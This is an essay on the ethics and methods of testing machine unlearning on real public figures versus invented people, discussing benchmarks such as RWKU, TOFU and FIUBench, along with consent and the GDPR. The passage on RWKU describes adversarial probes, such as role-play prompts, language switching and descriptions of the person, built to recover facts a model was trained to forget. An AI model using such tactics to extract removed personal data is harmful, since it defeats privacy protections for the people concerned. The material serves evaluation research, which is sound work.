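# Using Real Public Figures in Machine Unlearning Research: Privacy, Consent and Law

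## Machine unlearning and the ways real people enter it

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for making a trained AI model behave as if it had never learned certain data or facts. The usual justification is privacy. If a chatbot can recite details of someone's life, that person may want the developer to remove them, and training a new model for each request would cost far too much. To test cheaper techniques, researchers need someone for the model to forget, and they often choose famous people. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 of them, and *PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses 500. Both take the names from an online ranking of the most famous people of all time and the facts from Wikipedia. Neither is based on requests from the people listed.

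So researchers who want to give people more control over information about themselves run many of their experiments on named people who were given no say. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the experiments do to a model and whose facts they involve.

### From original model to unlearned model

The process starts with an original model. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A multimodal model also learns from images and can answer questions about a photograph. Researchers in this field say a model "knows" a fact when it reliably gives the right answer and "forgets" the fact when it stops doing so, without claiming that the model has a mind.

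Researchers then assemble two collections. The forget set holds the questions, texts or images whose content the model should forget. The retain set holds material the model should keep, and researchers use it to measure side effects. In the standard case, both sets are parts of the training data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the retained part as whatever remains after the forget set is removed.

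With language models, the data to be forgotten is rarely so easy to isolate. A model may have learned a fact about an actor's childhood from hundreds of web pages that nobody has catalogued, and Xu and colleagues warn that a conveniently assembled forget set can omit some of them. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to name a person or thing as the unlearning target and build a set of samples about it. The survey also divides the retain material into a neighbour set, which is close to the target in subject, and a world set, which covers general knowledge. If the target were a novelist, the cast of a film adaptation would belong to the neighbour set and the boiling point of water to the world set.

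Researchers then update the model, in most methods by changing its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Finally, they test it, ideally by comparing it with a second model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Because training involves chance, exact unlearning, the strictest standard, requires the updated and retrained models to follow the same probability distribution over possible outcomes. Matching answers on a finite list of questions is not enough. Approximate unlearning relaxes this standard, and nearly all work on large models is approximate.

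Full retraining is the standard for judging unlearning, but Qiu and colleagues point out that it is generally infeasible for language models because the datasets are so large and outsiders cannot see proprietary training data. Their looser goal is that the model should no longer memorise the content of the forget set and should preserve everything else.

For famous people, it is not even clear what the standard of comparison would be. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, an introduction for general machine-learning readers, Liu (2024) asks who a language model should think Joe Biden is, if not a politician. A retrained model might not recognize the name, or it might give a confident wrong answer. Liu treats such outcomes as equally possible and leaves the choice to the practitioner. Researchers who test unlearning on a president therefore decide what counts as successful forgetting before they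 measure anything.

### The objective, and gradient ascent

Whatever the yardstick, most methods pull the model in two directions at once. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. For unlearning, the researcher wants to raise the loss on the forget set and hold it down on the retain set. In symbols, the update looks for parameters θ that achieve

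$$\min_{\theta}\;\bigl[-L_{f}(\theta)+\lambda L_{r}(\theta)\bigr]$$

where L_f is the average loss on the forget set, L_r is the average loss on the retain set, and λ sets how much weight the retain set gets. With λ equal to 1 this is gradient difference, one of the baseline methods that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tried. Other methods put something else in place of the first term, and some add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

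Without the retain term, what is left is gradient ascent. Ordinary training computes the direction in which a small change to the parameters would lower the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats. Gradient ascent steps in the opposite direction, using only the forget set:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta}L_{f}(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here η is the step size, and the loss for a single question is −log P(answer | question). Suppose the forget set includes a question about an actor's birthplace, and the model gives the correct town a probability of 0.9. The loss is about 0.1. After some steps, the probability falls to 0.01 and the loss rises to 4.6. The formula doesn't specify what the model should answer instead, and the loss has no upper limit. When the probability is one in a million, the loss is 13.8, and the next step still raises it.

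Gradient ascent does damage because the loss it increases has no upper limit. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of the field, describe the method as highly sensitive to its settings and liable to degrade the model's general usefulness, and they present the retain set as the natural remedy. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, tested gradient ascent alone and gradient difference, which adds a retain set, on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that models already knew. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, a multimodal model, gradient ascent alone lowered accuracy on multiple-choice image questions about the targets from 74.9% to 64.8%. Accuracy on the items the model should have kept fell slightly more, from 72.3% to 61.0%. Gradient difference lowered accuracy to 4.3% on the targets and 48.5% on the retained items. That was the best overall balance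 of the nine methods tested on this model, but the team concluded that none of them solved the task.

A low score on the forget set can also mislead. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that only suppress its expression, for example by training the model to reply that it does not know. The score can also depend on whether the questions use photographs or text. Chew and colleagues applied RMU, a method that steers the model's internal activity on forget-set inputs towards random values, to the multimodal model Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy on image questions about the targets fell from 88.8% to 2.5%, but accuracy on text questions that gave the target's name fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. For a celebrity, a result like that would mean that the model can no longer identify the person from a photograph but still answers questions that give the person's name.

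### Why famous people are convenient

Models can acquire facts about a person at two stages. Pre-trained knowledge comes from the original large-scale training and includes most of the facts a model can produce about presidents and film stars. Researchers add fine-tuned knowledge afterwards in a much shorter round of training.

Fine-tuning lets researchers test unlearning on fictional people. They invent a set of biographies, train the model on them, and then try to remove some. Maini and colleagues could therefore fine-tune another copy of the model on only the biographies it should keep, and compare its answers statistically with those of the unlearned model. No one has such a copy for a real celebrity, because information about that person appears throughout the original training data.

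Researchers who study the removal of pre-trained knowledge need facts that are already present in whatever model they use. Famous people are suitable because the web mentions them so often that almost every model has learned about them, which is the reason Jin and colleagues give for choosing them. Guang and colleagues tested each draft question on Qwen3-VL-8B and discarded those where the model's answer scored below 0.5 for overlap with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. That left 12,167 questions with images, which they paired with text-only versions. Most questions about someone who appears on one obscure web page would probably fail such a filter. The people with the strongest practical interest in being forgotten are therefore often the least convenient subjects for this kind of test.

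Using what the model already knows also avoids the need for fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues argue that choosing a person as the target has another advantage, which is that it draws a clear boundary around what the model should forget. But Qiu and colleagues find that the many connections in real-world material make it hard to say where the forget set ends and the retain set begins. Biographies seem to support Qiu and colleagues, since any life story includes parts of other people's.

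Chew and colleagues compare eight earlier benchmarks (standard tests for comparing methods) for multimodal models, of which five use only invented targets, two use only real ones, and one uses both. Of the 18 benchmarks for language models that Qiu and colleagues tabulate, 12 rely wholly on real-world content, though this includes novels and scientific papers as well as people. Benchmarks about real people do not always test what a model learned in pre-training. OFFSIDE, a benchmark about football transfer rumours, has real targets, but researchers must first fine-tune the model on the rumours it is to forget. The newest work tends to test forgetting of what models already know. Chew and colleagues and Guang and colleagues take this approach, and *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of real-world knowledge to test whether forgetting from text carries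 over to images and the reverse.

### Four roles for a real person

The unlearning target is the most visible person involved, but not the only one. In an invented example, a team wants a multimodal model to forget Mara Velling, a film actor. It downloads press photographs of her and writes questions about her year of birth, her first film and her brother Jonas, with whom she once owned a bakery. To check for side effects, the team also downloads photographs of Teo Askarn, a retired sprinter, and writes questions about his career, which the model should answer as well after the update as before.

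Velling is the unlearning target. Askarn is a control person, whom the model is not meant to forget, included to test whether its other knowledge survived. Both are also sources of photographs. Jonas Velling, who has never been famous, is a relative named in someone else's profile.

Published work includes examples of each role. Control persons are easy to overlook because they appear even in benchmarks whose targets are fictional. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, invented all the people their models were to forget but added 153 real celebrities as a control. Maini and colleagues included questions about real authors for a similar purpose. Two later papers on new unlearning methods, *AIM* (2026) and *CUSE* (2026), still use the celebrity set to check that a model has kept its other knowledge. Researchers who reuse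 a benchmark in this way can keep experimenting with the same real people for years without anyone reconsidering whether to include them.

Liu and colleagues selected their celebrities from CelebA, a dataset of photographs of celebrity faces. Chew and colleagues collected pictures from the internet and checked them by hand. To prevent copyright infringement, they plan to release links to the sources instead of the images. This mainly protects the owners of the pictures, who are often not the people shown in them.

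Relatives and colleagues enter through the biographies of public figures, without being chosen for their own fame. Sample questions from Jin and colleagues ask for the maiden name of a novelist's mother and the name of a friend with whom he wrote a book. Facts about such people can be among those the model must forget or those it must keep. If Jonas Velling is the answer to a question in the forget set, the update makes the model less likely to produce his name. If he has his own Wikipedia page and his sister's page links to it, he might instead supply neighbour knowledge that the model must keep, since Jin and colleagues drew their neighbour questions from such links.

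An argument that works for one role may therefore fail for another. The claim that unlearning benefits its target, for example, doesn't cover the control person, whose facts the model is supposed to keep reproducing. Similarly, an argument based on fame applies much better to the actor than to her brother.

### The right to be forgotten as a motive

Most papers in this area justify the work by citing the right to be forgotten, a right, chiefly in European law, to make an organisation erase personal data, or a search engine delist it, under certain conditions. Maini, Jin, Guang and Liu and their respective colleagues all invoke it. According to Liu, the early research on unlearning arose mainly in response to Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Lawmakers did not have machine learning in mind. A company can comply easily enough when it keeps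 data in orderly records, as Google did when it removed links from its search index, but a trained model has no record to delete. By 2024 researchers had other motives besides privacy, including copyright and the removal of dangerous knowledge, but papers that test unlearning on people still usually open with the right to be forgotten.

Ren and colleagues sketch how a service built on this right would run. A developer releases a model, users who suspect it was trained on their data submit requests, and the developer unlearns the data and releases an updated version. A benchmark of famous people simulates the later steps but skips the request, since the researchers choose the names themselves. This is a workable way to measure a technique, and the right explains why the technique is worth having, but neither shows that anyone on the list wanted to exercise that right.

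### Who counts as a public figure

A public figure, in the broad sense, is anyone widely known through office, work or events. The term covers heads of state and actors, as well as people known for a single event, such as the survivor of a disaster or a bystander in a widely watched video. These people differ in ways that a ranking by fame does not capture, and the differences affect what researchers may do with their biographies. A head of state holds power that others have reason to scrutinise, and an actor has sought an audience, while the bystander may not have sought any attention.

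There are four competing views on whether researchers may use real public figures in unlearning tests. The first is that anyone, including researchers, may use facts already published about famous people. The second is that researchers should use invented people instead, so that no real person's life becomes test material. The third is that famous people keep some claim to privacy, including over what others do with the details of their lives. The fourth is that the public has its own claim to facts about famous people, so making a model forget those facts is what needs to be justified.

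## The view that famous people's published facts are free to use

On the most permissive view of unlearning research, a researcher may put a film star's birthplace into a test without asking the star, just as anyone may look it up and repeat it in conversation or print it in a quiz book. The clearest example of this view is RWKU, a benchmark with 200 famous people as its unlearning targets. RWKU draws its material from public pages and gives that as the reason it sees no privacy problem.

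### Building RWKU

In April 2024 Jin and colleagues took names from an all-time fame ranking by the polling company YouGov and matched each name to a Wikipedia page. They chose the 200 people with the most-viewed pages as the targets.

The team then gave passages from each page to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and had it write more questions than they needed. They asked LLaMA3 8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, these questions and kept only those it answered correctly. They then checked the format and type of the remaining questions by hand.

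The result was 13,131 forget probes, or about 66 per person. (A probe is a prompt that tests whether a model still knows something.) Of these, 3,268 are sentences with a blank to fill in and 2,879 are direct questions. The other 6,984 are adversarial probes, which use nine tactics to get an answer that the model seems to have forgotten. Some ask the model to play an expert, some put the question in French or Spanish, and some describe the person and ask for the name. Another 11,379 probes cover neighbouring knowledge, such as who plays Jack Torrance in the film of Stephen King's novel *The Shining*.

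RWKU gives an unlearning method only the original model and the target's name, with no collection of texts to forget. The team chose this partly for privacy, because in a real case the texts might be confidential, and feeding them to the model again could leak them a second time. Instead, the team had the model write short biographies of the target and then trained it to forget them. With gradient ascent on LLaMA3, this removed about as much knowledge as training on the Wikipedia text did, and it did less damage to neighbouring knowledge.

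The test revealed weaknesses that a simpler one would have missed. In the main experiment, the team had LLaMA3 forget one person at a time, scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one, and averaged the results over 100 people. One method, which trains the model to reply that it does not know, cut the score on direct questions from 76.4 to 13.4. But the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7, so the knowledge could still be retrieved by asking in a different form. Negative preference optimization, a modified form of gradient ascent, did better, cutting the score across all the forget probes from 79.6 to 26.2. But it also lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge from 90.7 to 72.6. When the team tried to remove 30 people at once, plain gradient ascent began to break the model altogether.

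A company that relied on direct questions could have told someone their data was gone when it was not. If testing on famous people exposes that kind of failure without harming them, that is a good argument for the permissive view.

### The ethics statement and the argument behind it

Jin and colleagues published RWKU in 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in its track for datasets and benchmarks. In a short ethics statement, they note that the information about these people is widely available on Wikipedia and infer that RWKU "does not raise any privacy concerns". On the paper's checklist, they answered yes to a question on whether they had discussed how they obtained consent from the people whose data they used. They explained that all the data is open source and publicly accessible, which does not address consent. They marked the questions about research with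 human subjects, including the one on ethics-board approval, as not applicable.

Ethics statements and checklists leave little room for argument, so it is fairer to judge the view by the best case one can build for it. That case has five premises:

1. Wikipedia already publishes the facts.
2. The models already hold them.
3. Testing a model on them exposes nothing new.
4. Famous people can expect others to discuss and examine their lives.
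5. Better unlearning will protect everyone, and private people above all.

It follows, on this view, that researchers may use the facts without asking.

The claims about Wikipedia, what models contain and exposure are empirical, and researchers can check them for a particular benchmark. The claim about scrutiny is mainly moral, because it assumes that famous people, who do expect attention, have no fair complaint about this particular use. The promise of better protection is partly a prediction about technology and partly a moral claim that benefiting some people can justify using facts about others.

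### Do the empirical premises hold?

Wikipedia does publish the facts behind most of the probes in RWKU, since GPT-4 worked from its pages. But the project also produced statements that Wikipedia does not contain. One sample probe asks under which alias the author of *Lord of the Flies* published and gives the answer as William Golding, his real name. One of the biographies of Stephen King that LLaMA3 wrote for the training stage dates his first novel to 1973, while the Wikipedia text gives 1974. For one method, the team had the model make up a biography of each target so that they could train it to prefer the false version. False statements in a training file may hurt nobody, but they can't be justified on the grounds that the truth is public.

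Some models already hold more of these facts than others. Before any unlearning, LLaMA3 scored 79.6 on the forget probes, Mistral 58.2, LLaMA2 53.8 and Phi-3 51.8. Some gap was likely, because the researchers had kept the questions that LLaMA3 could answer. The premise that models already hold the facts is true enough for the benchmark to work, but it shows that the researchers did not put the facts there. It will not reassure someone who objects to a company training on their biography at all.

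The claim about exposure is stronger for RWKU than it may seem, because RWKU used page views to choose people whose biographies were already the most widely read. An extra copy of a fact matters least for these people. Someone who wants to know where Taylor Swift went to school is unlikely to turn to a file of test questions instead of her Wikipedia page. Testing on real but obscure people would mean publishing questions and answers about people whose details few strangers have seen.

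Later research has applied the same claim to more than published facts. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a new method on ten of RWKU's famous people. They defend this on the grounds that the information is already public and that the method reveals only what a model has memorised. Starting with only a name, the method prompts the model for all the information it has about the person, splits the answers into individual claims, and asks follow-up questions to draw out more. A claim counts as memorised if the model repeats it consistently, even if it is false. The team reasonably includes false claims because a user of the model would receive them too. But a false claim that a model repeats about someone may not appear in any public source. So even if the method reveals only what the model has memorised, some of that information may not already be public.

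### Would private people benefit?

Much of the moral case for using famous people's facts depends on the possible benefit to private people. If unlearning tests on film stars lead to methods that can remove an ordinary person's address from a model, the small inconvenience to the film stars seems easy to justify. This argument assumes that methods that work for famous people will also work for little-known people, and the evidence on that is mixed.

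Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether well-connected facts are harder to remove than isolated ones. They wrote 300 prompts about US senators of 2000 to 2010, used another 300 about Harry Potter, and measured how closely the people and things in each prompt were linked in the source texts. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often. This pattern weakened but persisted (correlations of 0.16 to 0.33) after one unlearning method, which retrains a model to give generic continuations in place of the real ones. The pattern reversed (−0.14 to −0.25) after gradient ascent combined with a penalty for drifting from the original model on other material, so better-connected facts became less likely to survive.

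Shah and colleagues conclude in their ethics section that a well-documented public figure's information is harder to remove cleanly than a private individual's. Their results support this for the retraining method but suggest the opposite for gradient ascent, and they did not test any private individuals. This difference between the methods matters a lot for the permissive view. If facts about famous people are harder to remove, a celebrity is a demanding test case, and success gives some reassurance that the method would also work for private people. If those facts are easier to remove, as with gradient ascent here, testing on a celebrity could make a method look more effective than it would be for a private person who appears on only a few web pages.

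A second difficulty comes from the way RWKU filters its questions. People who ask a company to erase their data can't see what its model has learned, so their requests will often include facts that the model never learned. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of such requests using 20 invented authors. They trained a model on some facts about each author and then applied gradient ascent for 60 steps. When the request covered only facts that the model had learned, the average probability it gave to correct answers about other authors fell from 0.995 to 0.658. When the request also included an equal number of facts that it had never learned, that probability fell to 0.412. Adding those facts barely reduced the probability of the requested answers, which was 0.292 instead of 0.312.

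RWKU cannot measure this kind of damage because it excludes every question that LLaMA3 got wrong. That is reasonable for a test of whether models can lose what they know, but a private person's request would rarely list only facts that the model has learned. Defenders of the benchmark can fairly reply that no benchmark tests everything, and that a method which fails on RWKU is unlikely to be ready for real use. There is good reason to think that RWKU helps researchers reject bad methods, but less reason to think that a high score means private people would be safe.

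### What fame permits

The moral premise that famous people can expect scrutiny is common well beyond unlearning. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), a review of how researchers collect images of people, describes an apparently common assumption that "public persons" give up their right to privacy. One of its examples is MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of faces whose creators listed a million supposed celebrities, chose 100,000 of them and collected their pictures from search engines. After the release, many of the faces turned out to belong to people who were not public figures, including journalists and outspoken privacy advocates.

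RWKU is much less exposed to this mistake because its 200 people come from the top of a fame ranking, and are unlikely to include anyone who doesn't consider themselves famous. Still, the example shows that the premise depends on who is on the list, and researchers who want more targets will have to move down the ranking to people whom it fits less well.

Even among the most famous people, the reasons for scrutiny vary. Voters need to know how a senator voted, but the public has no similar need to know which school a singer attended or where a novelist went to elementary school. RWKU includes probes about both. The usual justification for examining public figures, that the public needs to hold them to account, does not cover such facts, though people are free to be curious about them and Wikipedia is free to publish them. The permissive view therefore has to rely on the weaker claim that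 the facts are already public and harmless.

### From reading to compiling

Even if all five premises are true, the inference from "anyone can read this" to "no privacy concern" is incomplete, because being able to read a fact is different from being free to collect it, reorganise it and publish the result for a new purpose. Many people who object to dossiers made from public records accept that each record is public. Whether collecting facts can wrong someone when no single fact does is a large question in the theory of privacy, and RWKU's ethics statement does not address it.

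The probes are also new material, with properties that the Wikipedia pages lack. Each person now has a set of short-answer questions, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and passages for testing whether a text was in a model's training data. Jin and colleagues released the benchmark under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it, and they promise to keep older versions available. This is good scientific practice, since other researchers need to repeat the tests on the same data. The drawback for people in the benchmark is that if Wikipedia's editors correct an error about them, or decide that a detail about their family doesn't belong in the article, the April 2024 version remains in the test.

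Defenders reply, with good reason, that encyclopedias also compile public facts. Wikipedia's editors gather facts about living people into one page without asking permission, and far more people read that page than will ever open RWKU. If compiling such facts were the problem, Wikipedia would be worse than the benchmark, and so would every biography and newspaper profile. A set of questions about a novelist's prizes adds so little to what these sources already publish that it seems odd to single it out.

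I think that reply succeeds for most of RWKU's direct questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences, which only rearrange what the article already tells any reader.

The argument that published facts are free to use is a less complete defense of the adversarial prompts, because encyclopedias do not publish tools for extracting facts that someone has tried to remove. The celebrities face little added risk, since their facts are still on Wikipedia. Private individuals face more, because the same tactics might recover facts about them that developers have tried to remove from a model. Shah and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own work, which could help an attacker find the phrasings most likely to recover deleted facts. They judge that the work helps developers more than attackers, who can already try such phrasings.

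Wikipedia also has editors who can respond to complaints from the people it describes. RWKU has a contact address and lets users submit additions, which the team promises to check, but it describes no procedure for people who want to be removed. Adding one would take little work and would make the benchmark more like the encyclopedia its defenders compare it to.

### What other researchers say about ethics

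Other teams that use real people differ widely in how much they explain the choice. The main text of *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* does not discuss ethics, although its 250 targets include named people as well as landmarks, films and companies. The researchers found photographs through image search and paired them with facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. In their worked example, they train a model to forget where Taylor Swift was born, whether the question gives her name or her picture. The paper opens by warning that models can memorise sensitive information, but it does not discuss whether its own use of people's faces needs justifying.

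Liu and colleagues gave their 500 invented targets computer-generated faces to avoid privacy concerns. They also used 153 real celebrities as controls, and they explain in a footnote that these profiles play no part in the unlearning. That doesn't explain why real faces are acceptable in one part of the benchmark when the other part was designed to avoid them.

Researchers also disagree about whether a published fact can still be sensitive. Jin and colleagues state that RWKU raises no sensitive issues because it relies on public sources. Guang and colleagues also worked from Wikipedia biographies, but labelled some of the facts sensitive. *ReLearn* (2025), a paper on a new unlearning method, includes a prompt for a language model to check sentences about public figures for privacy leaks. The prompt classes a person's profession, birth date and awards as public, but their parents' names and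 home address as private. By that standard, the RWKU probe about the maiden name of Stephen King's mother concerns private information. The prompt is not a legal analysis, and the name is on Wikipedia. Still, even researchers in this small field do not agree that a fact stops being sensitive once it is public.

Shah and colleagues give the fullest defence, with three reasons for using real senators. First, the facts belong to the public political record, such as votes, committee service and public statements. Second, the facts were already public when someone recorded them. Third, they limit the facts to the years 2000 to 2010 to exclude anyone currently in office and keep the research out of live political disputes. The third reason fails as stated, because some senators from that decade, such as Chuck Grassley and Susan Collins, served throughout it and were still in office in 2025.

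The restriction to the political record is more useful, because it depends on the kind of fact as well as on whether the fact is public. It would allow questions about how a senator voted on a bill but not about the senator's mother, even if her name had already been widely published.

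## The view that invented people should replace real ones

Limiting a test to a senator's public record protects the senator's mother, but the test still involves the senator. The second view avoids this problem by testing unlearning on invented authors or actors, whom a model learns about only through fine-tuning.

The arguments for replacing real people with invented ones are ethical and scientific. A test that uses biographies of invented people can't expose a real person or spread falsehoods about one, and it needs nobody's consent. Researchers who wrote the biographies also know exactly what they taught the model, and can compare the model with a copy trained without the biographies to be forgotten.

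The ethical argument is against using any real person in a benchmark, even as a control. The scientific argument applies mainly to the targets, because researchers need to know what the model learned about them. A team that cares mostly about experimental control can therefore invent its targets and still ask the model about real celebrities, as several teams have done.

### How TOFU works

The best-known benchmark of this kind is TOFU, which Maini and colleagues released in January 2024. It has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

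The team used GPT-4 to write the material. In a trial with a simple prompt, GPT-4 gave most of its 50 invented authors birth years between 1970 and 1980, and most of their book titles contained words such as "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". These patterns come from GPT-4's training data, and the team wanted fine-tuning to be the only source of knowledge about the authors. So for the final version they set each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from a dataset of real books.

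They then fine-tuned two models on all 200 authors. For one of them, Llama-2-7B, this training raised the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unlearning task was to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest.

To compare the unlearned model with a copy fine-tuned on only the authors to be kept, the team computed a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

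$$R=\frac{\text{average of }P(\text{wrong answer}\mid\text{question})^{1/n}}{P(\text{reworded correct answer}\mid\text{question})^{1/n}}$$

Here n is the length of the answer in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The exponent stops long answers from looking less likely just because they are long. The average covers five wrong answers. The team reworded the correct answer because a model might have memorised the original phrasing.

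One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. Suppose a model trained on her biography gives the correct answer a length-adjusted probability of 0.8 and the wrong ones an average of 0.1. The ratio of wrong to correct is then 0.125. A model never trained on information about her might give both 0.3, for a ratio of 1. If gradient ascent pushes the correct answer down to 0.01 and leaves the wrong ones at 0.3, the ratio is 30. A ratio that high also shows that the model was altered, because a model without that training would not rate the correct answer so far below the wrong ones.

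The team collected these ratios from both models and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They measured forgetting by the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value below 0.05 means the test distinguishes the unlearned model from one never trained on the authors. With two authors to forget, none of the four methods reached 0.05. With larger forget sets, some methods scored well, but only by making the model unusable. A model that outputs gibberish can pass the test because it assigns equally low probabilities to true and false answers.

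Results on this measure have improved quickly since then. By June 2024, the method in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) had reached 0.99 out of a maximum of 1 on the two-author task. A high value means only that the test found no difference, and the two-author task has just 40 questions with which to detect one.

Maini and colleagues justify the invented authors in TOFU by experimental control, not by a duty to famous people. They call removing famous people's data "much less critical" because these people are already in the public eye, and they expect most requests to come from people who appear in very few documents, such as a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. The invented authors stand in for such individuals, and only incidentally for celebrities. The ethical argument comes from other papers, such as *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, which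 credits TOFU's synthetic data with avoiding privacy concerns.

The scientific argument also weakens over time. It assumes that the invented authors appear only in the fine-tuning data, which was safe to assume for the models of 2023. But anyone can download TOFU, so a newer model's pretraining data may already include text about Carmen Montenegro, one of those authors. Researchers who use TOFU on a new model need to check for this first or invent new people.

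### Adding faces, languages and personal records

Later teams kept the basic design and added more material about invented people for models to forget. In *CLEAR*, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) made 3,770 pictures of TOFU's 200 invented authors. They found that methods that work on text or images alone mostly don't work on a model that handles both. The team ranked methods by how well they made the model forget in each setting. The ranking for the combined model had a correlation of only 0.2 with the ranking for images alone and 0.7 with the ranking for text alone.

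Dontsov and colleagues also give the fullest case for invented people. They argue that synthetic faces remove the privacy risks of real face datasets and ensure that no real person is misrepresented, which they link to the right to be forgotten. They add that a model may already have seen a celebrity's photographs, which would make the results harder to interpret. They also note that researchers can share synthetic faces without licensing problems. They expect real faces to be harder to erase, but did not test this.

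FIUBench adds more sensitive information. In *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) paired 400 synthetic faces with names, addresses, health records and criminal histories, and generated 20 questions about each person. They want the model, after unlearning, to still be able to describe a face, which the user can see anyway, but not to reveal the person's name or medical history. They criticise an earlier benchmark for using targets such as Van Gogh and Facebook, which nobody has a strong privacy reason to remove.

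Their own rationale is that simulation is the best way to study the situation of people who need the right to be forgotten, because such people are rare in training data and unknown to researchers. To check that the multimodal model LLaVA could not already produce the invented facts, they asked it the questions about 100 of the faces before fine-tuning, and 3.4% of its answers matched. In the simulation, models trained to refuse private questions stopped answering them, but a membership inference attack, an attempt to infer from a model's behaviour whether particular data was in its training set, showed that they had not forgotten the information.

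For *PEBench*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put each of 200 invented people into the same 40 scenes, so they could test whether a model that forgets a person in a picture also loses the ability to describe the event. Press photographs could hardly supply such a set, because no group of 200 celebrities has attended the same 40 events.

*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, December 2025) adds languages and finer control over what to forget. Its 1,000 fictional actors and directors are split evenly between English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and each has exactly 20 facts, such as a birthplace, a film award and a phone number. Researchers can ask a model to forget a whole person or only some facts. Forgetting only some facts is closer to what an actor would request if they wanted a phone number removed but not a filmography. The team say that the data has no connection to real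 individuals and that they designed the benchmark to follow the privacy principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

In one of their examples, the biography of the invented Monica Hughes gives her date of birth as 21 March 1987. The comparison model, which was not trained on that biography, answered 26 July 1984. A model trained on the biography and then trained to profess ignorance replied that it was not well versed in the subject. Savelli and colleagues regard that reply as a sign that the model had been trained on her biography. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* left open how a model should answer questions about Joe Biden after unlearning him. For Monica Hughes, researchers can check how a model that never learned about her answers, and in this case it made a confident guess.

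In September 2026, Sun, Li and colleagues introduced IDUnlearn-Bench in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* Its 60 invented people are the most detailed so far. Each has several pictures of their face and fingerprints, along with travel, financial, employment and medical documents. The researchers based the design on the GDPR and California's consumer privacy law, both of which define personal information by its link to an identifiable individual. They therefore argue that a test should check whether anyone could still identify the person from what remains in the model.

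Someone could often still use a model to link information to a person it had been made to forget. Researchers had the multimodal model Qwen3-VL-8B forget five people with a method that changes only selected parameters in the model's language component. Correct answers to direct questions about those people fell from 98.6% to 14.3%. But the rate at which the model confirmed that two pieces of evidence, such as two photographs, belonged to the same forgotten person rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. The right answer in that task is always yes, so some of the rise may reflect a greater tendency to agree. Among facts that the model could originally link to a person in both directions, it could still get from the person to the fact in 4% of cases and from the fact to the person in 60%.

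These experiments provide an argument for invented people that the permissive view can't match. The claim that published facts are free to use applies at most to information that is already public. Fingerprints, bank documents and medical records usually aren't public, yet they are the kinds of information people most want a model to forget. Researchers can publish an invented person's medical file and invite others to attack it, but they could not decently do the same with a real person's.

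Invented profiles may still contain real people's data, however. Ma and colleagues took names, birth dates and health records from one outside dataset and criminal histories from another, then combined them at random with the faces. The resulting profiles are wholly fictional only if the original records were. An invented name can also belong to a real person. Two of the friends in IDUnlearn-Bench are called Anna Schmidt and Maria Rodriguez, and many real women have those names. This overlap does little harm in a research model, where the rest of the profile fits nobody. It would matter more if someone released the fine-tuned model for general use, because the model would associate a common name with an invented medical history.

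### The photographs behind synthetic faces

To test multimodal models on invented people, researchers need faces for them, which come from image generators. Liu and colleagues used computer-generated portraits from the website ThisPersonDoesNotExist for the 500 invented people in MLLMU-Bench, and describe them as "free from privacy concerns". Whether that is right depends on how the generator was trained to produce faces.

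The website uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network. Developers train two networks against each other on a collection of images. The generator makes new images, the discriminator learns to distinguish them from those in the collection, and each improves in response to the other. To make faces that pass for photographs, the generator needs a collection of photographs of real people's faces.

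Dontsov and colleagues relied on this process twice. They generated faces with StyleGAN2, a later version, in batches of 32 and kept the eight from each batch that the discriminator rated best. They then compared the results with photographs of real people to check how realistic they were. The statistical distance from their faces to the celebrity photographs in CelebA was 74.4, and to WebFace, another set of real faces, it was 69.2. The two real sets were 62.1 apart. From this comparison, which itself used celebrities' photographs, the team reasonably concluded that their faces were nearly as close to real ones as the real datasets were to each other.

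Ma and colleagues took the faces in FIUBench from a dataset whose creator began with paintings, drawings, 3D models and generated images, then used StyleGAN2 to make them photorealistic. Even when a face began as a painting, its realism came from a network trained on photographs. Newer benchmarks use general-purpose image generators, which also learn from large collections of images. PEBench uses Flux, and IDUnlearn-Bench uses Google's Nano Banana for some of its pictures.

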